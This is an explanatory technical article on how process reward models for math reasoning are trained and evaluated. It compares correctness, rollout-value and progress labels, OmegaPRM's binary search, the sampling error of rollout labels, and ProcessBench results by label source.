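# Correctness, rollout value or progress: comparing training targets for step-level reward models

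## Three things a step score can estimate

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a solution, usually a large language model's solution to a mathematics problem. Researchers use the scores to find mistakes, choose among several solutions, guide the language model as it writes, and reward it during further training. What the score estimates depends on the labels in the PRM's training data. A label can record whether the step is correct, how likely the solution is to reach the right answer after that step, or how much the step changed that likelihood.

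### Policies, rollouts and reward models

The policy is the language model that writes the solutions. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a map from the problem and the steps so far to the next step. Formatting mostly determines where a step ends, typically at a line break. A policy picks its words partly at random, so ten attempts at one problem give ten different solutions, and only some may end in the right answer.

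Two standard methods choose an answer from N sampled solutions. Majority voting takes the most common final answer and needs no second model. Best-of-N keeps the solution that a reward model scores highest. Best-of-N cannot succeed on a problem where all N solutions are wrong, so *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples as an upper bound.

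The simplest option is an outcome reward model (ORM), which gives one score to a whole solution. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes this score as p = ORM(q, x), where p is the probability that response x to question q has the right final answer. The training labels are easy to produce, because each sampled solution gets a 1 if its final answer matches the known one and a 0 if it doesn't. But as Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a solution can reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, and this check will still mark it as correct.

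A PRM instead gives a score after every step. It computes each score using only the prefix, meaning the problem and the steps up to that point, so it can score unfinished solutions. To rank finished solutions, it needs an aggregation rule that turns the step scores into one solution score, usually the product, the minimum or the last step's score. Lightman and colleagues use the product, and *MATH-SHEPHERD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the minimum.

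### Correctness

The three targets are easiest to tell apart on one solution. Take an invented problem: how many whole numbers from 1 to 1000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5? The answer is 400. Suppose a policy has written three steps so far:

1. We want to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1000 that neither 2 nor 5 divides.
2. Add the number of multiples of 2 to the number of multiples of 5, take away the multiples of 10 (which that sum counts twice), and subtract the result from 1000.
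3. That gives 500 + 200 − 100 = 500 multiples of 2 or 5.

The sum in step 3 should come to 600. Everything else is fine.

The correctness target is a label $c_t \in \{0,1\}$, with 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one. The label comes from a human or from a judge model, which is a language model prompted to check each step for errors. The three steps here get the labels 1, 1 and 0.

Steps after the first error are harder to label. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, call a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Suppose a fourth step subtracts 500 from 1000 and arrives at 500, which is correct arithmetic but a false conclusion. Jia and colleagues avoid the problem by labeling the prefix instead, so that once a prefix contains an error, so does every extension of it. Uesato and colleagues had already used a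 similar convention, marking every step before the first major mistake as correct and the rest as incorrect. Under this convention, the step labels record only the position of the first error. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write this position as a number $j$ between 1 and $T+1$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $T+1$ means there is no error. In the example, $j = 3$.

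Instructions for labeling correctness tend to depend partly on how a step affects the rest of the solution. Uesato and colleagues' annotators could also count a step as a major mistake if it would have to be undone before reaching the solution. Lightman and colleagues had humans label steps as positive, neutral or negative, where a neutral step is correct and reasonable but does not advance the solution. Under this scheme, step 1, which only restates the question, is presumably neutral, step 2 positive and step 3 negative. Wang and colleagues, among others, use only two classes, so steps 1 and 2 get the same label.

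### Rollout value

A rollout is one sampled completion of a partial solution, checked only by its final answer. The model that produces it is the completer, which may or may not be the policy that wrote the solution. The rollout-value target is the expected final-answer accuracy of such completions:

$$Q_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathbb{1}(\text{final answer is right}) \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_t\,\right]$$

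where $x$ is the problem, $s_1, \ldots, s_t$ are the steps so far, the completer writes the rest, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Since each completion counts as 1 or 0, this is simply the probability of success from that point. Some recent papers, such as *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), write the completing policy into the symbol itself. It belongs there. A completer that rechecks every sum might recover from step 3 nearly always, and $Q_3$ would then be close to 1 with the step exactly as wrong as before.

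Nobody can observe $Q_t$ directly, so the label is an estimate from N rollouts, of which K succeed. Suppose the completer runs 8 rollouts per prefix on the invented problem and succeeds 4 times from the bare question, 4 times after step 1, 7 times after step 2 and 2 times after step 3. One of the two successful completions after step 3 might redo the addition. The other might drop the count and reason that only numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 qualify, which is 4 in every 10. Wang and colleagues describe two ways to turn these counts into labels. The soft label is the fraction K/N, which gives 0.5, 0.875 and 0.25 for steps 1 to 3. The hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise, so all three steps get 1.

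It is tempting to read the hard label as a rounded version of the soft one, but it estimates a different quantity. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $Q$, the chance that the hard label comes out as 1 is

$$1 - (1 - Q)^N.$$

For $Q = 0.25$ and $N = 8$, the probability of a positive hard label is about 0.90. So a step from which three in four completions fail will usually still get a positive hard label, and adding more rollouts makes this more likely. A hard label of 1 means roughly that the completer still has some chance of reaching the correct answer.

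The soft label does track $Q$, but with noise. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* that K/N is a finite-sample estimate and that a second batch of rollouts from the same prefix could give a different K. The noise is substantial at N = 8. When the true value is 0.5, exactly four rollouts succeed only 27% of the time, and the count is at least two away from four 29% of the time.

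### Progress

The progress target is the change in rollout value across one step:

$$A_t = Q_t - Q_{t-1}$$

with $Q_0$ standing for the value of the bare problem. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, take this from reinforcement learning, where the same quantity has the name advantage. It runs from −1 to 1. In the example the first step scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the second 0.875 − 0.5 = +0.375 and the third 0.25 − 0.875 = −0.625.

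| Prefix ends after | Successful rollouts | Correctness | Hard rollout label | Soft rollout label | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the problem itself | 4/8 | – | – | – | – |
| step 1, restates the question | 4/8 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| step 2, finds the method | 7/8 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 | +0.375 |
| step 3, slips in the sum | 2/8 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.625 |

*Four ways to label the same invented solution. The rollout counts are invented too.*

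Progress needs no rollouts beyond those used to estimate the values, but it is the difference between two estimates, so it includes the noise of both. With eight independent rollouts before the step and eight after it, the standard error of the difference can reach 0.25, compared with 0.18 for a single soft label. A measured progress of +0.125, or one extra success in eight, is therefore very weak evidence that the step helped.

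Progress also adds up in a useful way. Summing over a whole solution, the intermediate values cancel:

$$A_1 + A_2 + \cdots + A_T = Q_T - Q_0.$$

After the last step nothing remains to complete, so $Q_T$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Any two correct solutions to the same problem therefore have the same true total progress, however different their steps. Compared with an answer check, the progress target adds only the division of that total among the steps. Setlur and colleagues combine progress with rollout value in an effective reward for each step, $Q + \alpha A$, where $\alpha$ is a weight, $Q$ comes from the policy they want to improve, and $A$ comes from a separate policy that they call the prover. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) treats this combined reward and the plain rollout value as two baselines.

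### Where the labels come apart

In the table, only the hard label misses the slip altogether. Zhang and colleagues remove cases like this one with consensus filtering, which keeps a training solution only if the rollouts and a judge model agree on where the error is. Here, a competent judge would point to step 3, but the hard labels show no error.

The soft label reflects the error, but it also gives step 1 only 0.5, even though that step is correct, because the completer solves this problem only half the time anyway. On a harder problem with a starting value of 0.125, an equally correct first step would score 0.125, which is lower than the score of the actual error in the example. Rollout value depends on the difficulty of the problem and the quality of the earlier steps as well as the quality of the step itself. Subtracting the previous value removes most of that effect, though how far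 a value can rise or fall still depends on where it started.

Progress and correctness can also disagree. If step 2 had proposed listing all thousand numbers and crossing out the bad ones, the plan would have been valid, but the completer might have made mistakes in most attempts. The step would then have a correctness of 1 but negative progress. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe the difference as one of direction, since correctness evaluates the steps already taken while value estimates whether the reasoning will end well.

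None of this is visible in the form of the trained model. Many PRMs minimise the same cross-entropy loss whatever the label $y_t$ is:

$$-\sum_t \left[\, y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t) \,\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the model's score. For any given prefix the loss is lowest when $r_t$ equals the average label, so human labels push the score towards the probability that the step is valid, and soft rollout labels push it towards $Q_t$. Both scores lie between 0 and 1. (Progress can be negative, so it needs a different loss, or a subtraction of two value scores.) Even an ORM can end up as a value estimator. Uesato and colleagues train theirs to predict the final outcome after every step, and in the middle of a solution that amounts to a rollout value with a single rollout as its label.

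The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues reserve "PRM" for models that judge the current step and call forward-looking models value models. Gadetsky and colleagues also define PRMs by correctness, but note in a footnote that others define them as value functions. Li and colleagues interpret process rewards as success probabilities. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses "correctness label" for both hard and soft rollout estimates. It is therefore safer to check how a paper produces its labels than to rely on what it calls them.

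### What the scores are for

A step score may serve four uses, and a target that suits one of them need not suit another.

**Finding errors.** Step error detection is the task of naming the first wrong step in a solution, or saying that there is none. The usual test is ProcessBench, a collection of model-written solutions that come with the position of the first error. Its headline number, the F1 score, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, $a$ on solutions with an error and $b$ on solutions without one:

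$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A model that never reports an error has $a = 0$ and scores zero. Correctness labels match this task directly. A rollout value needs a cutoff, and a cutoff of 0.4 that flags step 3 in the example would also flag the harmless first step of the harder problem.

**Picking answers.** Best-of-N usually checks only the final answer, so a solution with two errors that cancel out counts as a success. An accurate correctness score would rank that solution low, whereas an accurate rollout value at its last step would rank it high. Lightman and colleagues multiply step scores because the product represents the probability that every step is correct. Multiplying rollout values doesn't give the chance of success, because each value already includes the risk of failure in later steps. In the example, their product is about 0.11, although the estimated chance of success from the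 end of step 3 is 0.25.

In beam search, the policy generates several next steps for each of a few partial solutions, and the reward model's scores determine which of the extended solutions to keep. Only a limited number can be kept, so a valid step that leads to a dead end takes a place another solution could have used, but a correctness score doesn't penalize it.

In reinforcement learning, the policy shifts towards whatever earns reward, including unwanted behaviour. If every valid step earns one point, a policy can collect ten points by restating the question ten times. Under a progress score, those ten steps earn roughly nothing, but the reward now depends on the completer. If the completer recovers from every mistake, the reward will hardly penalise mistakes.

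## How the labels for each target are made

The labels for the three targets differ widely in the effort they take to produce and in the errors they tend to contain. To compare the effort, suppose a policy has written a 16-step solution with its first error in step 11 and a wrong final answer.

### Human labels

PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released with their paper, is the standard source of human labels in the comparisons ahead. Its problems come from MATH, a collection of competition problems with known answers. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line.

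Under the labeling instructions, a positive or neutral step must be correct and reasonable, and may contain only computations that are easy to verify. Every other step is negative, including a true step that squeezes too much algebra into one line. A positive step must also advance the solution, and a person judges whether it does, without using rollouts. Lightman and colleagues got their best results by counting neutral steps as positive when scoring solutions, which largely removes the progress requirement.

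Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. A reference solution might have steered them towards one method, whereas the answer can help a labeller who has misunderstood the problem.

In the first phase of the project, labellers saw several alternative next steps at each point and could write their own if all of them were negative. This was slow because many alternatives repeated each other and some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. Only about 5% of the labels come from this phase. In the second phase, labellers received complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. On the 16-step solution, they would label steps 1 to 11 and leave steps 12 to 16 unlabelled. Lightman and colleagues point out that this takes about as much work as judging the whole solution without an answer to check against, because a labeller has to look for the first mistake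 either way.

Lightman and colleagues also selected which solutions to label. In each of the second phase's ten rounds, the generator sampled many solutions per problem, the best PRM so far ranked them, and labellers received the highest-scoring ones with a wrong final answer. Such a solution contains at least one step that the PRM has misjudged, so its labels should be informative. In a smaller experiment, where a large PRM replaced the labellers, they estimated that this kind of selection was 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling randomly chosen solutions. As a result of the selection, only 13.2% of the second-phase solutions end in the right answer, although 74.1% of their labelled steps are correct. A PRM trained on PRM800K therefore differs from one trained on rollout labels in its training solutions as well as its labels.

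Candidates to label in the second phase had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. Each round then included another 10 to 20 test problems, and the researchers dropped labellers whose quality fell too low. The raw dataset has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Excluding the quality-control labels and the steps that labellers could not complete leaves about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, or roughly 11 per solution. Human labels are a noisy reference too, since the 75% pass mark allows a fair amount of disagreement, although it is not an error rate.

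### Judge-model labels

A judge model can do the same job from a prompt. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, to label 860,000 solutions. They gave it the problem and the solution, with numbered tags around each paragraph, and instructed it to recalculate and check the paragraphs in order. When the judge finds an error, it must describe it, suggest a correction, skip all later paragraphs and conclude "Incorrect". If it finds no error, it concludes "Correct".

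A perfect judge would write 11 analyses for the 16-step solution, one per step, and stop at step 11, the first wrong step. Steps 1 to 10 then get the label 1, and step 11 gets 0. This takes one long generation per solution, however many steps there are. The prompt doesn't include the correct answer, so the method also works on problems with no recorded answer, where rollout labels are impossible.

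However, the judge also makes mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues report its error rates on ProcessBench. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct correctly identifies the first wrong step in 62.8% of the solutions that contain an error. On the much harder Omni-MATH problems, it does so in only 36.6%, and in the rest it either misses the error or puts it in the wrong place. It seldom rejects correct solutions, wrongly finding fault with 3.1% of them on GSM8K and 9.1% on Omni-MATH.

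QwQ-32B-Preview, a smaller model built for long reasoning, finds 55.7% of the first errors on Omni-MATH but rejects 32% of the correct solutions. OpenAI's o1-mini finds 74.8% and rejects 8.3%. All three models date from 2024, and newer judges presumably do better. But judge-model labels vary widely in quality, so a comparison that uses a weak judge provides little evidence about correctness labels in general.

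Judges may also have more trouble with usefulness than with validity, as one study outside mathematics suggests. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for a system that searches for documents and answers questions from them, using QwQ-32B as the judge. The researchers relabelled 50 of the system's runs by the same criteria and agreed with the judge on 84% of the steps. They then compared the labels with a frontier model's, using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that give an answer, 0.52 for search steps and 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the judge had to decide whether the step added new useful information. The last figure is uncertain because reasoning steps made up only 10% of the audit.

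Labeling steps with a proof checker avoids relying on the judge's opinions. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of a written proof with a line in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and labels the step according to whether Lean accepts the line. But a correct step can get the wrong label if its translation into Lean fails. In one example, a step correctly uses the fact that $x - y$ divides $x^m - y^m$, but the Lean line refers to the library result in a form that the installed version does not accept, so the step is labeled as a misapplied theorem.

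Even a perfect checker would need a rule for steps that lack a justification. *LeanPRM* marks the first such step, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference explains most of its model's shortfall on ProcessBench, but doesn't test that explanation directly.

### Rollouts from every step

*MATH-SHEPHERD* replaces the labeller with a completer and an answer key. Wang and colleagues built their dataset as follows:

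1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model on the GSM8K and MATH training sets for one pass, then sampled 15 solutions per problem from each.
2. They removed duplicates, which left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH.
3. For each step of each solution, they had the completer, a mathematical language model called LLemma-7B, write 8 completions from that point.
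4. They checked each completion's final answer and computed both a hard and a soft label for the step.

Math-Shepherd trained its main PRM on the hard labels for convenience. A standard language-model pipeline can train the model, without changing it, to output one of two tokens that stand for "has potential" and "no potential".

The 16-step solution needs 16 × 8 = 128 completions this way, although the last 8 can be skipped because the final answer already gives the label of the last step. If the dataset's 440,000 solutions had just five steps each, labelling them would take 17.6 million completions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the computing cost but expect it to stay well below the cost of human annotation.

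These labels can misjudge a step's correctness in two ways. The completer can recover from a wrong step, which gives a false positive, or fail to finish from a correct one, which gives a false negative. Suppose the completer succeeds 10% of the time after some wrong step, and also 10% of the time after a correct step in a very hard problem. Sampling more completions can't distinguish these two steps, because their success rates are the same. It only makes false negatives less common and false positives more common.

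To check how often this matters, Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from the GSM8K training set by hand and compared their labels with hard labels from several completers. With 4 completions per step, 86% of the labels matched when LLaMA2-70B was the completer, and 85% matched with a 13-billion-parameter completer. An older method, which marks a step as correct if it follows from some step of a reference solution, reached at most 75.6%. Hard labels became less accurate above 4 completions, which Wang and colleagues attribute to false positives, but soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones as the number of completions grew.

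The 86% figure is useful but limited. It comes from 160 steps, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 81% to 91%, even if the steps are independent of each other. It was measured on labels made by LLaMA2-70B with 4 completions per step, whereas the training data came from LLemma-7B with 8. It also covers only GSM8K, the easier of the two datasets, and not the MATH labels, where false negatives should be more common.

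The labels also depend on the completer. Wang and colleagues found that larger completers made labels closer to the human ones. When they removed the test questions from a completer's training data, its labels became much worse. They conclude that a completer should see the questions in advance. This suggests that labels for new problems would be less accurate than those in the check. Anyone who reuses a rollout dataset therefore gets labels that reflect its completer's abilities.

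### OmegaPRM: searching for the first failing prefix

If a PRM only needs to learn where the first error is, running rollouts from every step is wasteful. Luo, Liu and colleagues at Google present a cheaper method, OmegaPRM, in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*. It takes a solution with a wrong final answer and runs 8 rollouts from the midpoint. If at least one succeeds, it treats the first half as correct and continues in the second half. If none succeeds, it continues in the first half. The 16-step solution takes four rounds:

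| Round | Rollouts start after | Successes among 8 | First error must be in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 8 | at least one | steps 9–16 |
| 2 | step 12 | none | steps 9–12 |
| 3 | step 10 | at least one | steps 11–12 |
| 4 | step 11 | none | step 11 |

*Binary search on the invented 16-step solution, assuming that the rollouts behave as the method requires.*

That is 4 × 8 = 32 rollouts, a quarter of the 128 needed to label every step. In general, with $k$ rollouts per prefix and $M$ steps, binary search reduces the number of rollouts from $kM$ to about $k\log_2 M$. A scan that starts at step 1 and stops at the first prefix without a success is a stricter baseline. It would take 88 rollouts here, and about 68 on average if the error is equally likely to be in any of the 16 steps, so binary search takes roughly half as many on average. However, binary search gives a success rate only for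 the prefixes ending at steps 8, 10, 11 and 12, so there are no soft labels for the others.

The search relies on a strong assumption, which Luo and colleagues state as having no false positives or negatives. Every prefix before the first error must produce at least one successful rollout, and every prefix from the error onwards must produce none. The rollout value therefore has to drop to practically zero at the first error and stay there. A completer that corrects mistakes violates this assumption.

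Suppose another 16-step solution has its first error in step 6, but the completer still succeeds 10% of the time after step 8. With probability 0.57, at least one of the 8 rollouts from step 8 succeeds, so the search moves to the second half and misses the error in step 6. If all later rollouts fail, it reports step 9 as the first error, and steps 6 to 8 count as correct. The search can also mark a correct step as wrong. If the first eight steps are correct but the completer succeeds only 10% of the time from there, all 8 rollouts fail with probability 0.43, and the search reports one of those eight steps as the first error.

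Labelling every step has the same problem, but the problem can show up in the labels. If rollouts from steps 6 and 7 fail but one from step 8 succeeds, either the completer recovered or the earlier rollouts were unlucky. Binary search tests too few prefixes to reveal most such contradictions. It finds a boundary between a prefix from which the completer succeeded and a later one from which it didn't. This boundary is at the first error only if the assumption holds.

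To limit these errors, Luo and colleagues ran 32 rollouts on each of the 12,000 training questions and discarded questions where the rollouts were all right or all wrong. Some difficult questions remain, because a single success in 32 is enough to keep a question. If the completer's true chance of success is 1 in 32, and a correct first step does not improve it, all 8 rollouts from that step fail 78% of the time.

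Most of OmegaPRM's efficiency gain probably comes from reusing rollouts. Each round of the search produces 8 completions, many of which are new solutions with their own errors. OmegaPRM stores them in a tree, where each node is a prefix and solutions that begin the same way share their early nodes. It then picks a stored rollout, runs a binary search on it, adds the new prefixes to the tree and repeats. It stops after 100 searches per question or when no candidates remain.

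The choice of the next rollout follows an idea from PRM800K, which is to look for wrong solutions that ought to have been right. With the paper's settings, a rollout of $\ell$ tokens (word pieces) from a prefix with success rate $v$ gets the priority

$$0.5^{\,1-v}\cdot 0.9^{\,\ell/500}.$$

For a 250-token rollout, this is about 0.87 if 7 of the 8 rollouts from the same prefix succeeded and 0.52 if only one did. The search therefore favours failed rollouts from prefixes that often lead to success, and slightly favours shorter rollouts. A further term favours prefixes the search has rarely visited.

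Luo and colleagues define OmegaPRM's steps by length rather than by line breaks. Their search stops when a piece is shorter than one-sixteenth of the average solution length, so a label can belong to a fragment that ends mid-sentence. They argue that a PRM does not need meaningful step boundaries. That may be true for training, but such fragments make the labels hard to compare with human ones, since a person cannot easily say whether half a sentence is correct.

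Luo and colleagues report that the same computing budget produced 15 million labelled examples with OmegaPRM and 200,000 with rollouts at every step, a 75-fold gain. Binary search accounts for a factor of four on a 16-piece solution, so the remaining factor of about 19 must come mainly from the tree. But many of the examples in a tree share a question and a prefix, so the 15 million examples probably don't contain 75 times as much information as the 200,000. The researchers kept a random 1.5 million for training.

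### Sampling error

With $N$ independent rollouts from a prefix whose true value is $Q$, the standard error of a soft label is

$$\sqrt{\frac{Q(1-Q)}{N}}.$$

For $Q = 0.5$ and $N = 8$ this is $\sqrt{0.25/8} \approx 0.18$. The error is largest at $Q = 0.5$ and shrinks as $Q$ approaches 0 or 1, so the labels are noisiest on problems that the completer solves about half the time. Zhang and colleagues also call estimates from 8 completions crude and high-variance, and doubt that the gain from more completions would justify the extra compute.

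For a progress label, the variances of the two estimates add if their rollouts are independent, and with both values near 0.5 the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{8}+\frac{0.25}{8}} = 0.25.$$

| Rollouts per prefix | Standard error of a soft label | Standard error of a progress label |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

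*Standard errors when the true values are near 0.5.*

A progress label therefore needs twice as many rollouts per prefix as a soft label for the same standard error. In practice it needs even more, because progress is smaller than the value. If ten steps take a solution from a value of 0.5 to 1, the average progress is 0.05 per step, a fifth of the standard error at 8 rollouts per prefix. Distinguishing a true progress of 0.1 from zero by the usual margin of two standard errors takes about 200 rollouts per prefix when the values are near 0.5.

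The errors in consecutive steps' progress labels are also linked. The estimate after step 5 is added when calculating step 5's progress and subtracted when calculating step 6's. If neither step changed anything, an unlucky batch of rollouts after step 5 still makes step 5 look harmful and step 6 look helpful. Someone reading the labels could easily take this for a mistake and its correction.

### Progress labels

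Setlur and colleagues deal with the noise by running more rollouts and fitting a model to the estimated values. They sample complete solutions and run 20 rollouts from each prefix they keep. For the 16-step solution, starting from the bare problem and from the end of each of the first 15 steps would take 320 rollouts, ten times as many as the binary search. For each policy, they collect more than 300,000 prefixes with estimated values and train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to predict the value from the prefix. A step's progress is the model's prediction after the step minus its prediction before it.

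The model smooths out random variation in the rollout results. It can't memorise the variation in every batch, at least if training stops early enough, so its prediction for one prefix draws on the results for many similar ones. This smoothing introduces a different kind of error. If two prefixes look nearly the same to the model, it will predict nearly the same value for both, and the progress score may not reflect a small but decisive mistake. More rollouts per prefix would not necessarily fix this.

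A limited budget can be used to label more solutions or to run more rollouts from each prefix. Setlur and colleagues found that more solutions worked better on small budgets and more rollouts per prefix on large ones, judging by the accuracy of beam search with the resulting PRM. Choosing the prefixes deliberately also improved results, especially when there were few solutions to start from. They took a failed completion of a high-value prefix, found the first step at which the value estimate dropped to zero, and kept the prefixes up to that point. OmegaPRM similarly prioritises wrong solutions from promising prefixes.

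Their labels can also change without any new rollouts. The prover, the policy under which they measure progress, is often a best-of-K version of the policy they want to improve. It makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them is right, so its value follows from the original one:

$$Q^{(K)} = 1-(1-Q)^K.$$

In the invented counting problem, the values were 0.5 for the bare problem and after step 1, 0.875 after step 2 and 0.25 after step 3. With K = 4 they become 0.94, 0.94, 1.00 and 0.68. The progress of step 2, which introduced the method, shrinks from +0.375 to +0.06, and the progress of step 3, which contains the slip, goes from −0.625 to −0.32. The solution and the rollouts are the same, but a good idea gets much less credit with a stronger prover, which would probably have found it anyway.

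Some researchers turn progress into a yes-or-no label instead. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), which is about writing software tests, marks a step as positive if its rollout value is high enough relative to the value before it. If there is no earlier step or the earlier value is zero, this comparison doesn't work, so the step needs a value of at least 0.5. The researchers checked 450 of these labels by hand and corrected 46, about 10%. That is lower than the 14% disagreement in *MATH-SHEPHERD*, but the tasks differ, and the reviewers here could see the labels they were correcting. People tend to accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen themselves, so the true disagreement may be higher.

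## Measuring whether a step score finds errors

The most direct test of a step score is whether it identifies the first mistake in a solution. On ProcessBench, human experts decided what counts as a mistake, so even a PRM that predicts rollout value perfectly could score badly on it.

### How ProcessBench works

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four existing test sets. From easiest to hardest, these are GSM8K, with 400 solutions, and the competition sets MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, with 1,000 each. Twelve open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Since each model breaks lines differently, the researchers removed all line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones so that each paragraph holds one complete step of reasoning.

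The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an exam first. Unlike the labellers of PRM800K, they saw a reference solution, because they hesitated over the harder problems without one. Three annotators looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth, until three gave the same position. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three of the five annotators agreed.

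Even among the solutions kept in ProcessBench, annotators often disagreed at first about where an error was. On Omni-MATH, the first three annotators agreed on 80.1% of the correct solutions but only 47.8% of those with an error. The discarded solutions were presumably the hardest to judge, so ProcessBench results probably overstate somewhat how well models find errors.

The scoring is strict. If a solution contains an error, the model must name the exact step, and naming step 7 when the error is in step 6 earns no more than missing it altogether. Take a PRM that names the right step in 12.7% of the solutions with an error and passes 41.3% of the correct ones. Its F1 score is

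$$F_1=\frac{2\times 12.7\times 41.3}{12.7+41.3}\approx 19.4.$$

The ordinary average of the two accuracies would be 27.0, but F1 is closer to the lower one. Picking at random among the steps and "no error" would give an F1 of about 11, since Omni-MATH solutions have about eight steps on average.

The overall score is the unweighted average of the four subsets' F1 scores, so the 400 GSM8K solutions count as much as the 1,000 from Omni-MATH. Some groups are fairly small, partly because the experts found errors in many solutions with the right answer. OlympiadBench has 339 correct solutions, so an accuracy near 50% on them has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points.

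### From a score to a verdict

Evaluating a PRM on ProcessBench requires converting its step scores into the location of the first error. The usual rule is to choose the first step whose score falls below a cutoff, or to report no error if none does. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, uses a fixed cutoff of 0.5.

That cutoff means something different for each target. With a correctness score, it flags steps that are more likely to be invalid than valid. With a score trained on soft rollout labels, it flags every step from which the completer fails more often than it succeeds, and on a hard problem the completer may already be in that position before the first step. With hard labels from 8 rollouts, the score estimates the chance that at least one rollout succeeds. This chance is 0.5 when

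$$1-(1-Q)^8=0.5,\quad\text{so}\quad Q\approx 0.083,$$

and the same cutoff flags only steps from which the completer succeeds less than about one time in twelve.

Hard and soft rollout labels both rise with $Q$, so a well-chosen cutoff on either score should flag nearly the same steps. Consistent with this, an early trial by Zhang and colleagues trained one PRM on hard labels and another on soft labels from the same rollouts, and both had an average F1 of 40.2.

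The cutoff also has to be chosen on some dataset. For two PRMs from the company Skywork, Zheng and colleagues first applied the cutoff with the highest F1 on GSM8K to all four subsets, then repeated the evaluation with the best cutoff for each subset. With the best cutoff for OlympiadBench, the larger PRM, Skywork-PRM-7B, passed 48.1% of the correct solutions there instead of 31.9%, so the GSM8K cutoff had been too strict for harder problems. It also located slightly more of the errors, 18.9% instead of 17.9%. A more lenient cutoff flags fewer steps, but it can locate more errors because the search stops at the first flagged step. If a stricter cutoff causes a false alarm at step 2, the search never reaches a real error at step 5.

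Choosing a cutoff per subset raised this model's average F1 from 42.1 to 43.9, and its OlympiadBench F1 from 22.9 to 27.1. Zheng and colleagues treat the higher figures as upper bounds because they chose the cutoffs on the same solutions they scored. The effect is modest but not negligible, and it matters most when comparing a model whose cutoff was tuned on the test data with one whose cutoff was not.

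A correctness score also allows a verdict without any cutoff. If $r_t$ is the probability that step $t$ is valid given that the earlier steps are, the probability that the first error is in step $j$ is

$$(1-r_j)\prod_{t<j} r_t,$$

and the probability of no error is the product of all the $r_t$. Gadetsky and colleagues use the most probable position as the verdict of their judge-model baseline. Suppose a solution has three steps and each scores 0.6. A cutoff of 0.5 passes the solution, but the probability that all three steps are valid is only 0.22, and the most probable verdict is an error in step 1, at 0.40. This rule would make no sense for rollout values, which are not probabilities that a step is valid.

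### Four sets of labels for one base model

The most informative comparison of label sources comes from Zhang and colleagues, who are on the Qwen team at Alibaba that made ProcessBench. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on four sets of labels. Two sets came from rollouts. One was the public Math-Shepherd data, and the other was a larger set that the team made the same way with its own, stronger models. For the third set, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the solutions in that larger set. The fourth was PRM800K, which humans labeled.

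| Training labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 46.4 / 95.9 | 18.9 / 96.6 | 7.4 / 93.8 | 4.0 / 95.0 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen's solutions | 860,000 | 62.3 / 91.2 | 35.2 / 71.9 | 12.7 / 41.3 | 12.1 / 54.4 | 40.1 |
| Judge model, Qwen's solutions | 860,000 | 44.0 / 99.0 | 33.5 / 94.8 | 24.7 / 97.1 | 22.3 / 95.4 | 46.5 |
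| Humans, PRM800K | 264,000 | 53.1 / 95.3 | 48.0 / 90.1 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 | 56.5 |

*ProcessBench results by label source. Each pair gives the percentage of errors located and the percentage of correct solutions passed.*

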